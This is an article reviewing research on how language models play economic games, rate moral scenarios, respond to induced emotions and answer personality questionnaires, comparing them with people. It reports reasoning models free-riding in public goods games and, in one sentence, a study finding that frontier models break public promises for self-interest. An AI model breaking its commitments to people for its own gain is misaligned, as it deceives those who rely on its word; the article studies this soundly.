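In late 2024, developers began to release reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Li and Shirado compared four of these with models that answer directly, made by the same companies. The instructions they gave the models began neutrally ("You are participating in a study") and did not mention being a helpful assistant.

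In a social dilemma, individual and group payoffs conflict. In their prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players start with 100 points each. Each can keep the points or give them all to the other player, which doubles them.

| | Partner gives | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| You give | You 200, partner 200 (total 400) | You 0, partner 300 (total 300) |
| You keep | You 300, partner 0 (total 300) | You 100, partner 100 (total 200) |

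Giving lowers your own payoff by 100 points and raises the combined payoff by 100, whatever your partner does. A player who considers only their own payoff will keep the points, and two such players earn half of what two givers would have earned. The public goods game was also all-or-nothing, but it had four players, and contributions doubled before the group shared them.

| Model, 100 trials per game | Given as dictator | Cooperates, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates, public goods |
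|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 29.7% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32.1% | 96% | 93% |

Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning reduces cooperation in all four families, and every pair in the table fits that conclusion. But the size of the drop varies widely. The reasoning models from OpenAI and Google mostly stopped cooperating, while Claude barely changed. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning, so its cooperation rate had little room to fall.

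The Claude comparison deserves extra weight because the researchers switched extended thinking on and off in a single model. GPT-4o and o1 are separate models released seven months apart, and the researchers had to assume that they share the same foundations. Other differences in training could explain some of the gap between them.

The dictator results also look less selfish beside human data. All four reasoning models gave less than their counterparts, but even DeepSeek-R1, at 27.6%, gave slightly more than the 26% that people gave in Mei and colleagues' data. The comparison is rough because the wording differed between the studies. Still, reasoning seems to have removed most of the altruistic lean in the dictator game for two of the models, without making any of them less generous than people.

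Li and Shirado also tested whether the models would spend points to punish someone who had behaved badly. In one game, another player takes points from a third person, and the model can spend 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and o1, a reasoning model, in 59%. When the model itself was the victim, GPT-4o punished in only 13% of trials and o1 in 4%. Gemini's reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning counterpart in both games. DeepSeek-R1 punished less than DeepSeek-V3 when it was the victim (79% against 90%), but slightly more when someone else was. R1 also demanded about 22% of the money as responder in the ultimatum game, compared with 10% for V3. The effect of reasoning on punishment is therefore much less consistent than its effect on cooperation.

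### Mixed groups

To see how the two kinds of model play together, Li and Shirado formed groups of four from GPT-4o and o1, in every proportion. Each kind of group played a ten-round public goods game 100 times, without being told how many rounds there would be.

Groups of only GPT-4o kept cooperating at a very high rate and earned 3,932 points on average. Groups of only o1 cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740. In groups with two of each, o1 became somewhat more cooperative and GPT-4o became much less cooperative. Cooperation in these mixed groups fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

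In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it collected its share of the project's returns without contributing. But groups with more o1 players earned less overall. If companies each chose a model by comparing individual earnings in mixed groups, they would all pick o1 and earn less than if they had all picked GPT-4o.

### Free-riding when players can punish

People in public goods games often cooperate better when they can reward contributors or punish free-riders. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues gave models these options in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), following an experiment that Gürerk and colleagues ran with people in 2006.

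Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, a player first joins one of two groups, only one of which allows sanctions. Everyone then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into the group's project. The payoff from this stage is

payoff = (20 − own contribution) + 1.6 × total contributions / number of players in the group

If all seven are in one group, each contributed token returns about 0.23 tokens to the contributor and 1.6 to the group as a whole. The contributor therefore loses about 77% of each token they put in, whatever the others do.

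Members of the group with sanctions get another 20 tokens to keep or spend. Each token spent either rewards another player with 1 token or punishes them by taking away 3. If nobody uses sanctions, each player finishes the round with 52 tokens when everyone contributes fully and 40 when nobody contributes. Sanctions create a further dilemma, because every player would rather have someone else spend tokens on enforcement.

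| Players | Average contribution, of 20 | Free-riders (5 tokens or fewer) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
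| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |

The figures average five runs per model, except for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini, which had one run each because of the cost. The paper presents reasoning models as free-riders. That description fits o1-mini, whose contributions declined over the rounds until cooperation collapsed. Its written reasoning was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, since the others were unlikely to give more without a threat of sanctions. The description fits o3-mini much less well, because at low and medium effort it hardly ever free-rode and consistently contributed around 10 tokens.

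o3-mini's average contribution rose with each increase in reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. At high effort, some players gave a lot and others almost nothing. There was only one run at that setting, so I would not read much into the last increase.

The comparison with people gives little support for an altruistic lean. Only Llama contributed as much as the human players. GPT-4o, which looks generous in the dictator game, contributed 25% less than people. The models were gentler than people only in how they enforced cooperation. People punished more often than they rewarded, and every model did the reverse.

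### Is this what happens when people think it over?

GPT-4o's behaviour resembles that of the people in David Rand and colleagues' experiment, who cooperated less when they took longer to decide. It cooperated in 96% of public goods games when it answered directly and in 33% when researchers had it reason through 15 steps first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut cooperation by more than half.

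But the content of the reasoning steps, and not just their number, may have affected the result. GPT-4o generated the steps itself from the game's description, and one list ends with the instruction to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". A model that acts selfishly after writing this is following its own instruction, and it might have acted differently if the last step had been to consider the group. An experiment could separate the two effects by holding the number of steps fixed and varying what they were about.

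The human finding is disputed. In one experiment that Li and Shirado cite, extreme time pressure made people more selfish, so it isn't clear that a model matches human behavior when it becomes more selfish with extra steps.

The pattern is weaker still in later models. In a 2026 comparison of 25 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at almost the same rate with and without thinking (39.3% in one condition and 39.8% in the other). Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. The sharp drops in Li and Shirado's table may reflect how OpenAI and Google trained their early reasoning models more than the effects of reasoning in general.

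### Models from 2025 and 2026

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compares 25 models from seven developers across 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. The newest models include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompts label the options with neutral letters.

Coordination scores were similar for all 25 models, between 0.62 and 0.85. Cooperation rates were not.

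| Model | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.5% |

The four largest Claude models all had cooperation rates between 69% and 71.5% over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Affonso cites an average of about 37% for people, but in single-round games, which is not quite the same measure. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative with each generation, while Google's Flash models became more cooperative. Trust also varied, from almost none in GPT-5 nano to somewhat above the human average in Claude Opus 4.5.

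Models with similar overall cooperation rates can behave differently in the last round. People cooperate 10–20% of the time in the final round of such games, when the partner can no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in that round, while Gemini 3 Pro, which had cooperated in more than half of cases through round nine, dropped to zero. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but allows that it may not apply the textbook argument for defecting in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% after its partner had defected, so copying the partner's previous move until the end would produce much the same last-round rate.

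These numbers call for some caution. The nine frontier models played only against scripted opponents, once per combination of game and opponent, while the 16 mostly smaller models also played against each other. Many models cooperate only with partners who cooperate, so their rates depend on whom they met. The Haiku models, at about 40%, faced different opponents from the larger Claude models, so the gap between them may not come from cooperation increasing with capability, as Affonso suggests. The study also reports 51,906 trials in total, but the design for the smaller models alone accounts for 54,560. None of this explains GPT-5 nano's low score, because it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its partner had done so.

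*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) concludes that frontier models easily break public promises for self-interest, which adds to the evidence against a general altruistic lean.

### Where the lean holds

The strongest evidence of altruism comes from the dictator game, where nearly every chat model tested gave at least as much as people did, including the reasoning models of early 2025. The direct-answer models usually gave close to half. There is less dictator-game evidence on the newest models, because Affonso focuses on cooperation.

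In the trust and public goods games, the altruistic lean is small or absent. I think much of the pattern arises because chat models very often choose half when a game lets them choose an amount. Half is far more than people give in the dictator game, slightly more than they send as investors in the trust game or contribute in an ordinary public goods game, and much less than they contribute when free-riders face punishment. The models therefore look more generous than people in some games and less generous in others, mostly because the human average changes.

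When models must choose between cooperating and defecting, with no middle option, results differ even for the same model. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96% of Li and Shirado's single-round prisoner's dilemmas but only 8.3% of the time in Affonso's repeated games. Li and Shirado's prompt described cooperation as giving points to a partner, while Affonso's identified the choices only by letters and payoffs, so either the wording or the repetition could explain the difference. Llama-3.3-70B contributed more than people in the game with sanctions, but in Affonso's games it cooperated only 14.3% of the time after its partner cooperated and 22.2% after its partner defected. GPT-4o was more consistent in Li and Shirado's games, cooperating almost every time in single rounds and at a very high rate over ten rounds with copies of itself. Anthropic's larger models also cooperated more than people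 in both single-round and repeated games, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the single rounds and later models played the repeated ones.

Researchers can also remove the altruistic lean on purpose. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) describes models that, after calibration, reproduced the overall pattern of human cooperation without persona prompts.

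The newest models with cooperation results in these studies are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results don't cover the several generations of models that developers have released since April 2026. Scores for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% between versions 2.0 and 3, so an older model's score doesn't reliably predict its successor's.

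## Do models respond to changes in a game as people do?

The tendency toward altruism is clearest in the dictator game, one of the most widely studied games in economics. A chat model's training text very probably contains many descriptions of the rules and of what people usually do. A model may therefore give half because something in it works like a preference for fairness, or because "half" is a common answer in print, and either process would produce the same average.

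Changing the game can help to distinguish a preference for equal outcomes from a repeated answer. Suppose the recipient already has $100 when the dictator divides another $100. A dictator who wants both players to end up equal would now give nothing, but a program repeating the usual answer would still give $50. The stronger test is therefore whether a model's choices change when people's do, in the same direction and by a similar amount, and stay the same when people's choices stay the same. Mei and colleagues changed the wording in a few ways, which altered GPT-3.5's gifts as dictator but left GPT-4's at $50. Other researchers have made larger changes to the game and compared the results with human data.

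### Predicting what people give

In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict other people's choices instead of making its own. They collected the instructions from 108 dictator-game experiments run in 12 countries. For each experiment, they asked GPT-4 how 1,000 people in that country would choose.

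| Standard dictator game | People | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Give half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Give everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |
| Average share given | 30.6% | 42.4% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted that people's choices would cluster at giving nothing, half or everything, so it had learned something about how people play. It probably wasn't recalling individual studies, because its accuracy did not differ significantly between studies from before and after 2021, when its training data ended. But it overestimated people's generosity in 74 of the 94 standard experiments. It also played differently from how it expected people to play. It predicted that people would give 42.4% on average and that many would be selfish, but in Mei and colleagues' games it gave exactly half every time.

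In eight of the experiments, the dictator could also take money from the recipient. GPT-4 correctly predicted that people would give less when they had this option. But it predicted that they would still give money on average (0.176 on the paper's scale), when they actually took money (−0.167).

In six other experiments, players chose between getting everything and getting nothing, and only the verb describing the options differed. 29% of people chose the altruistic option when the selfish one was to "steal", but only 5% did when the altruistic one was to "boost" the other player. GPT-4 predicted 55% for "steal" and 36.8% for "boost". It correctly predicted that "steal" would lead to the most altruistic choices but missed most of the other differences between verbs.

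### The 11–20 game

A less famous game makes it harder for a model to rely on published results. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) used one that the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels.

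The safe choice is 20, which guarantees 20 shekels. But a player who expects the other to choose 20 should choose 19 and collect 39.

| If you expect the other player to ask for | Your best request | You receive | Steps of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 39 | 1 |
| 19 | 18 | 38 | 2 |
| 18 | 17 | 37 | 3 |
| 17 | 16 | 36 | 4 |

Economists call this level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps. No single number is safe from being undercut, so in equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing strategy, players choose at random among several numbers. Each number they use must earn them 20 on average. Asking for 19 earns 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for 20, so that chance must be 5%. By the same calculation, players choose 19 with a probability of 10%, 18 with 15%, 17 with 20% and 16 with 25%, which leaves 25% for 15.

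The 108 people in the original experiment typically chose 17, three steps down. Gao and colleagues ran eight models 1,000 times each between February and April 2024. They compared each model's distribution of choices with the human one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here runs from 0 (identical) to about 0.69 (no overlap).

| Player | Choices | Divergence from people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 19 every time | 0.50 |
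| Claude 3 Opus | 19 in about 99% of sessions | 0.49 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20 in about 99% of sessions | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 | Widely spread, average 15.5 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4 with the original article to consult | Average 18.5 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o trained further on the human answers | Average 17.4 | 0.01 |

GPT-4 chose 19 every time, and its divergence from the human results implies that only about 12% of people did. The only model statistically indistinguishable from people was a version of GPT-4o that had been trained on the human results. Including real respondents' age, income, religion and other details in the prompt did not bring the answers closer to people's.

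When GPT-3.5 explained requests such as 15, it often wrote that the number was the most it could earn. That is wrong, and suggests that the model misread the rules. The choices alone can therefore mislead, because a request for 15 looks like five steps of strategic thought, more than most people manage.

The researchers also used two variants that Arad and Rubinstein had designed. In one, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11, which makes 20 more attractive as a starting point. People then chose 19 more often and reasoned fewer steps. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their choices, and GPT-3.5 shifted towards 12. In the other variant, every number below 20 pays the same 17 shekels before any bonus, so going lower than 19 costs nothing extra. People's choices barely changed, while GPT-3.5 switched to 19 every time. GPT-4 again did not change its answer.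 This matches people, but it is little evidence that GPT-4 responds to changes as they do, because it gave the same answer in all three versions of the game.

### Language, role and safeguards

Translating the game changed some of the models' answers. GPT-4's answer was 19 in English and almost always 20 in Chinese. GPT-3.5's average was 15.5 in English, 17.5 in Chinese and 18.1 in German. Gao and colleagues compared all of these with the same human sample, so we can't tell from their results how much people's choices would vary between languages. People's choices do vary between samples, and the 143 Americans the researchers recruited reasoned fewer steps than the original players.

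Telling GPT-4 to act as a "rational" or a "human" player made no difference. Either role made GPT-3.5's answers less varied, but the averages were almost identical (15.26 and 15.27). Telling a model to play as a human evidently does not make its choices more like people's.

Gao and colleagues also suggest that safeguards from post-training affected play, because Claude 3 Opus's outputs sometimes justified requesting 20 as fair. The evidence for this is thin, since Opus requested 20 in only about 1% of sessions and a model's explanation of its choice may not describe what produced it. For example, GPT-4's explanation for requesting 19 was loss aversion, but it did not request less in the variant where doing so would not have reduced its payment.

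The answers also sometimes changed over time. Claude 3 Sonnet's answer was 20 shekels almost every time in April 2024 and 19 almost every time in October. Gao and colleagues describe such changes as small. This one was only one shekel, but it affected nearly every answer.

The researchers checked whether familiarity mattered by asking each model 100 times to state the rules of the 11–20 game and of the better-known beauty contest, in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. The models stated the beauty contest's rules correctly 75–100% of the time and the 11–20 game's almost never. Earlier studies had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest. These results fit the idea that models do better in games that appeared in their training data, but they don't prove it, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it, and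 the two games differ in other ways. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and a newer one may have been trained on Gao and colleagues' paper.

### Changing a word in a moral scenario

An earlier study by Danica Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 of those scenarios and changed a few words in each to change its meaning. A sample of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), while the models rated both.

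| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Closing the elevator on an elderly neighbor → mosquito | −2.4 → 1.2 | −3.5 → −3.3 |

All four models' ratings agreed almost perfectly with people's on the original scenarios. The agreement fell sharply on the reworded scenarios because the models' ratings changed too little.

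| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning. This explains GPT-4o-mini's results well, but it is too strong a conclusion for Llama and Centaur, whose ratings changed about half as much as people's did.

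The researchers also wrote the new versions to expose this weakness, and some are very odd. A model might treat "elderly mosquito" or "shave" as a mistake and rate the usual sentence, even though the instructions said strange wording was deliberate. But GPT-4o-mini's rating hardly changed for "rightfully convicted prisoners", which is an ordinary phrase. Schröder and colleagues note that larger models make fewer errors with opposites and negations, so newer ones may do better on these items.

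### Inducing emotions

Psychologists have found that people's moods affect decisions that have nothing to do with the cause of the mood. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether the same is true of language models, mainly using Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before it answers. They induced emotions either by describing the emotion in the prompt or by steering, which means adding a pattern of numbers associated with the emotion to the model's internal activations while it runs.

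| Emotion and task | Change in people | Change in Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fear, gambling | Gamble less | Gambles less |
| Anger, gambling | Gamble more | Gambles more |
| Sadness or disgust, ultimatum responder | Reject more unfair offers | Rejects more |
| Sadness, dictator game | Give more | Gives more |
| Anger, legal cases | Punish more severely | Punishes more severely |
| Anger, help for welfare recipients | Give less | No clear change with prompts, gives more with steering |
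| Anger, judging evidence | Rely more on stereotypes | No clear change |

The model's behavior often changed in the same direction as people's, but often by a different amount. When a prompt described even mild fear, the model never gambled. Frightened people are more cautious, but they still take a bet that is good enough. Steering had smaller and less reliable effects, but they looked more human because the model still gambled more as the expected payoff improved.

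The prompt results are weak evidence of anything like an emotion, because the training text includes the common knowledge that frightened people avoid risks. In the paper's illustration, the model identifies the gamble as the better choice, then declines it because the user wants it to show fear. The steering results are more interesting, because no instruction mentions an emotion. But steering also made the model's written reasoning sound frightened, and a cautious choice may just be the most likely way for a frightened passage to end.

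Qwen3 also differed from people before anyone induced an emotion. People usually demand more to sell an object than they would pay to buy it, but the model set a lower price for selling than for buying. So a model's choices can shift as people's do even when its initial choices differ from theirs.

### Centaur, the strongest case for a human-like response

Centaur has the best results on new tasks. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. They trained it to predict only the people's responses, not the instructions.

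In the main test, Centaur reads a transcript of what a person has done so far and predicts the next choice. The score is the negative log-likelihood, −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. The table converts the average scores back into typical probabilities, so higher values in the table are better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Specialised psychological models |
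|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new type of task | 19% | 15% | – |

For the second test, the researchers took a task from the training data about spaceships looking for treasure and changed the story to one about magic carpets. For the fourth, they had kept all logical reasoning experiments out of the training data. Centaur also predicted people's choices well in six further sets of experiments, including moral decisions and economic games. These results are hard to explain as memory of particular experiments. The comparison with psychologists' specialised models somewhat favours Centaur, because psychologists normally fit those models to each individual, and here each model used one set of parameters for everyone.

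Centaur did less well on other new tasks. It did no better than ordinary Llama on Schröder and colleagues' reworded scenarios. In the 11–20 game, Gao and colleagues found that Centaur's choices were closer to people's, with a divergence of 0.20, than those of any ordinary model given only the rules. But some Llama 3 models came slightly closer when the prompt included a few example answers or told them to take a deep breath. Centaur also chose 17, the typical human answer, in at most a tenth of sessions, and chose 11 more often.

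### Predicting people and behaving like them

A model can predict a person's next choice well without behaving like a person. Suppose someone chooses option A 50 times and then, when A stops paying, switches to option B for another 50. A program that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice will be wrong only once in 99 predictions. But if the program plays the game itself by repeating its own last choice, it will never switch, even after its option stops paying.

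Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, gave Centaur a task in which the better of two options becomes the worse one halfway through. Centaur predicted the choices of a standard mathematical model of learning better than Llama did. But when it had to continue from its own choices, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. Because the choices it predicted didn't come from people, this part of the study shows less about human behaviour than it might seem to. Centaur also made many more mistakes than people on a card-sorting test outside its training data, often because it kept following a rule after the rule had changed.

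Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur on its own and reported success. In a task that involves balancing trying out options against choosing the best one so far, it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored about as much as they did. Namazova and colleagues used the same task but looked at individual choices. People explore more when they have many choices left, and they increasingly pick the better option as they go. Centaur reproduced neither pattern, even though its total score was similar to people's.

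Even if a model imitated people perfectly, that would not show that its behaviour comes from the same mechanism. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur provides no account of how human thought works, and that the same method could fit data from any source, including non-human ones. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also disputes the inference from similar behaviour to similar cognition.

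Binz and colleagues have some evidence against the criticism that Centaur would fit any behavior. It predicted people's moves in economic games 64% of the time, but an artificial player's only 35% of the time. The trained model is therefore specific to people, although the same training method might work just as well on artificial players. The researchers also found that Centaur's internal activations were better than Llama's at predicting brain scans of people doing a decision task. This is closer to evidence about mechanism, but two systems can contain related information and use it differently. They describe turning Centaur into a theory of cognition as the next step. Before then, it can still help find choices that existing theories fail to predict.

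Centaur shows that training a language model on human choices can make it respond more like people. ChatGPT's developers did not have that goal, so Centaur's success is not evidence that ordinary assistants respond as people do.

### Nothing at stake

None of these changes gives the model anything to lose. A person who gives away $50 can no longer spend it, but a chat model only writes "$50", and telling it "you will be paid" just adds text to the prompt.

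In a 1994 experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, human dictators gave more when the money was hypothetical than when it was real. A chat model is therefore most fairly compared with people who are also playing for imaginary money, and its generosity as a dictator would probably look less unusual next to theirs. This comparison is still imperfect, because people playing for imaginary money know what it is like to give up real money and can take that into account.

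The lack of stakes can't explain why models differ so much from one another, though. No model in Li and Shirado's games had anything to lose, yet GPT-4o nearly always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and DeepSeek-R1 never did. If having nothing to lose were enough to make a model generous, both would have cooperated.

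## What do personality questionnaires report about chat models?

Chat models usually describe themselves as open-minded, conscientious, agreeable and calm. They give much the same answers when a researcher repeats the questionnaire under the same conditions. But a persona prompt or a conversation in which the model plays a therapy client can change the profile a great deal.

### The usual profile

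*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* compares three generations of OpenAI's models with people on the 44-statement Big Five Inventory (BFI). Each model answered the questionnaire 20 times. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 5, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Respondent | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
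|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.98 (0.66) | 3.55 (0.73) | 3.18 (0.90) | 3.66 (0.72) | 3.04 (0.88) |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.58 (0.12) | 4.06 (0.12) | 3.78 (0.11) | 4.24 (0.13) | 1.96 (0.20) |
| GPT-4o | 4.68 (0.25) | 4.12 (0.32) | 3.15 (0.28) | 4.27 (0.32) | 1.98 (0.39) |
| GPT-5 | 4.69 (0.17) | 4.69 (0.16) | 3.10 (0.37) | 4.27 (0.18) | 2.11 (0.21) |

GPT-5 rates itself about 1.6 human standard deviations above the average person on conscientiousness, about one above on openness and about one below on neuroticism. Extraversion is the only trait on which it rates itself close to the average person. GPT-4o's profile is nearly the same, except that its conscientiousness is lower than GPT-5's.

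Other companies' models give similar answers. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that studies consistently find modern models high in openness and agreeableness and low in neuroticism. An early comparison, *AI Psychometrics*, called the profiles of six English-language models "surprisingly homogeneous".

Sophie Körner and colleagues at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz compared seven models with 70 people in a study that *Scientific Reports* published in November 2026. The models described themselves as more agreeable and conscientious and less neurotic than the people did, according to Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026). Most of the models were old by then. Mediafax's *Ce personalitate cred că au chatboții AI?* lists GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Gemini 2.5 among them.

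In Mei and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 ranked in the bottom fifth of people on both agreeableness and openness. In the table above, by contrast, it scores nearly one standard deviation above the human average on both traits, which is higher than roughly four-fifths of people if human scores follow a bell curve. The two studies used different questionnaires and human samples, and perhaps different releases of GPT-3.5. A claim that a model is more agreeable than people is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the questionnaire and the human sample.

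### Repeating the questionnaire

The standard deviations in the table are much smaller for the models than for people, as expected when a single respondent answers repeatedly. With a spread of 0.1 to 0.4 points, one run predicts the next fairly well. Changing the temperature, or the amount of reasoning GPT-5 did, altered the spread but hardly changed the averages.

That may not hold for every model. In *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) gave six models the BFI-2, a newer version of the questionnaire, at several temperatures. They found significant differences on four of the five traits and describe the models' profiles as temperature-dependent.

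Longer gaps between tests have produced mixed results. *Personality testing of large language models*, a 2024 paper in *Royal Society Open Science*, tested seven models at two points in time and concluded that their stability was limited. Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?* reports that Llama 3 and GPT-4o were steadier than GPT-4 and Gemini. A developer can change a model between tests without changing its name, so a shift over weeks doesn't necessarily mean that one fixed model is inconsistent.

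Körner and colleagues repeated the Big Five questionnaire after a day and found a correlation of 0.88 between the two sets of results. They consider this comparable to typical human values, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟*. But Nautilus reports that they retested only one chatbot. In people, a retest correlation shows whether those who scored highest the first time do so again. A single chatbot can't be ranked against others, so the 0.88 must measure something else, perhaps whether it gave high ratings to the same statements on both days.

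### Changing the language

In a study published in *Royal Society Open Science* in 2026, researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China gave the BFI-2, a 60-statement personality questionnaire, to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat. All five chatbots answered in English and Mandarin, and Le Chat also answered in French, with 30 runs per language. The scores differed between languages, but the differences for which Digital Trends gives figures are tiny.

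| Open-mindedness, of 5 | English | Mandarin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 4.74 | 4.81 | +0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.83 | 4.81 | −0.02 |

The BFI-2 has 12 statements for each trait, so ChatGPT-4o's change is equivalent to moving one answer by slightly less than one step on the five-point scale. With 30 runs that vary little, a statistical test can detect a difference this small, but nobody would notice it in conversation. Both models also scored near the top of the scale in both languages, which left little room for an increase. Gemini changed on other traits, describing itself as more conscientious and less prone to negative emotion in Mandarin.

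The researchers also compared the chatbots' answers with survey data from the United States, China and France. No model fully matched the people of the corresponding country, so answering in Mandarin evidently does not make a chatbot respond like a typical Chinese person. The study could not separate the effect of language from the effects of training data, model design or the translation of the statements.

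Digital Trends connects these results with Anthropic's finding, from real conversations, that Claude acts differently depending on the language and model version. The two findings are compatible, but a change in how Claude treats users is not the same as a change of a few hundredths of a point on a questionnaire.

### Self-descriptions in the models' own words

Because a questionnaire limits the respondent to five possible answers, Körner and colleagues also asked for written self-descriptions in German, prompted by questions about how the writers see themselves, how others see them, what they hope for and how they behave under stress. The 70 people wrote one text each, and the seven models wrote ten each. Ten people and six models then rated each writer's personality and guessed whether the writer was a person or a machine.

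The human judges of these texts also rated the chatbots more favourably than the human writers on all five traits, with the largest difference in emotional stability, as Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Chatbots halten sich für besonders stabil* reports. The models differed less from one another in these ratings than in their questionnaire answers, so some of the apparent personality differences between models may depend on the questionnaire format.

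For the human writers, the researchers compared the judges' ratings with the writers' own questionnaire scores. The average correlation was 0.28 for the human judges and 0.33 for the model judges. Both groups did better than chance on the Big Five traits and self-esteem, but not on narcissism.

People were much better than models at recognising machine-written text.

| Judges | Human texts identified | Machine texts identified | Overall | Overall, texts of similar length |
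|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 71% | 83% | 74% |
| Models | 95% | 38% | 67% | 67% |

The models correctly identified 95% of the human texts but also attributed 62% of the machine texts to people, so the first figure overstates their ability to tell the two apart. They were no better at recognising their own writing than anyone else's. Two of them, Gemma and Gemini, came close to the average human judge. The machine texts were longer, and eight of the ten human judges mentioned length as a clue. When the researchers reduced the differences in length, the human judges' scores fell by about nine points and the models' scores did not fall. The remaining clues included the machines' analytical or technical language, while people wrote more about feelings and leisure.

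Körner and colleagues regard the consistent profiles as patterns in how the models generate answers, not as evidence of a real personality.

### One model as 1,250 respondents

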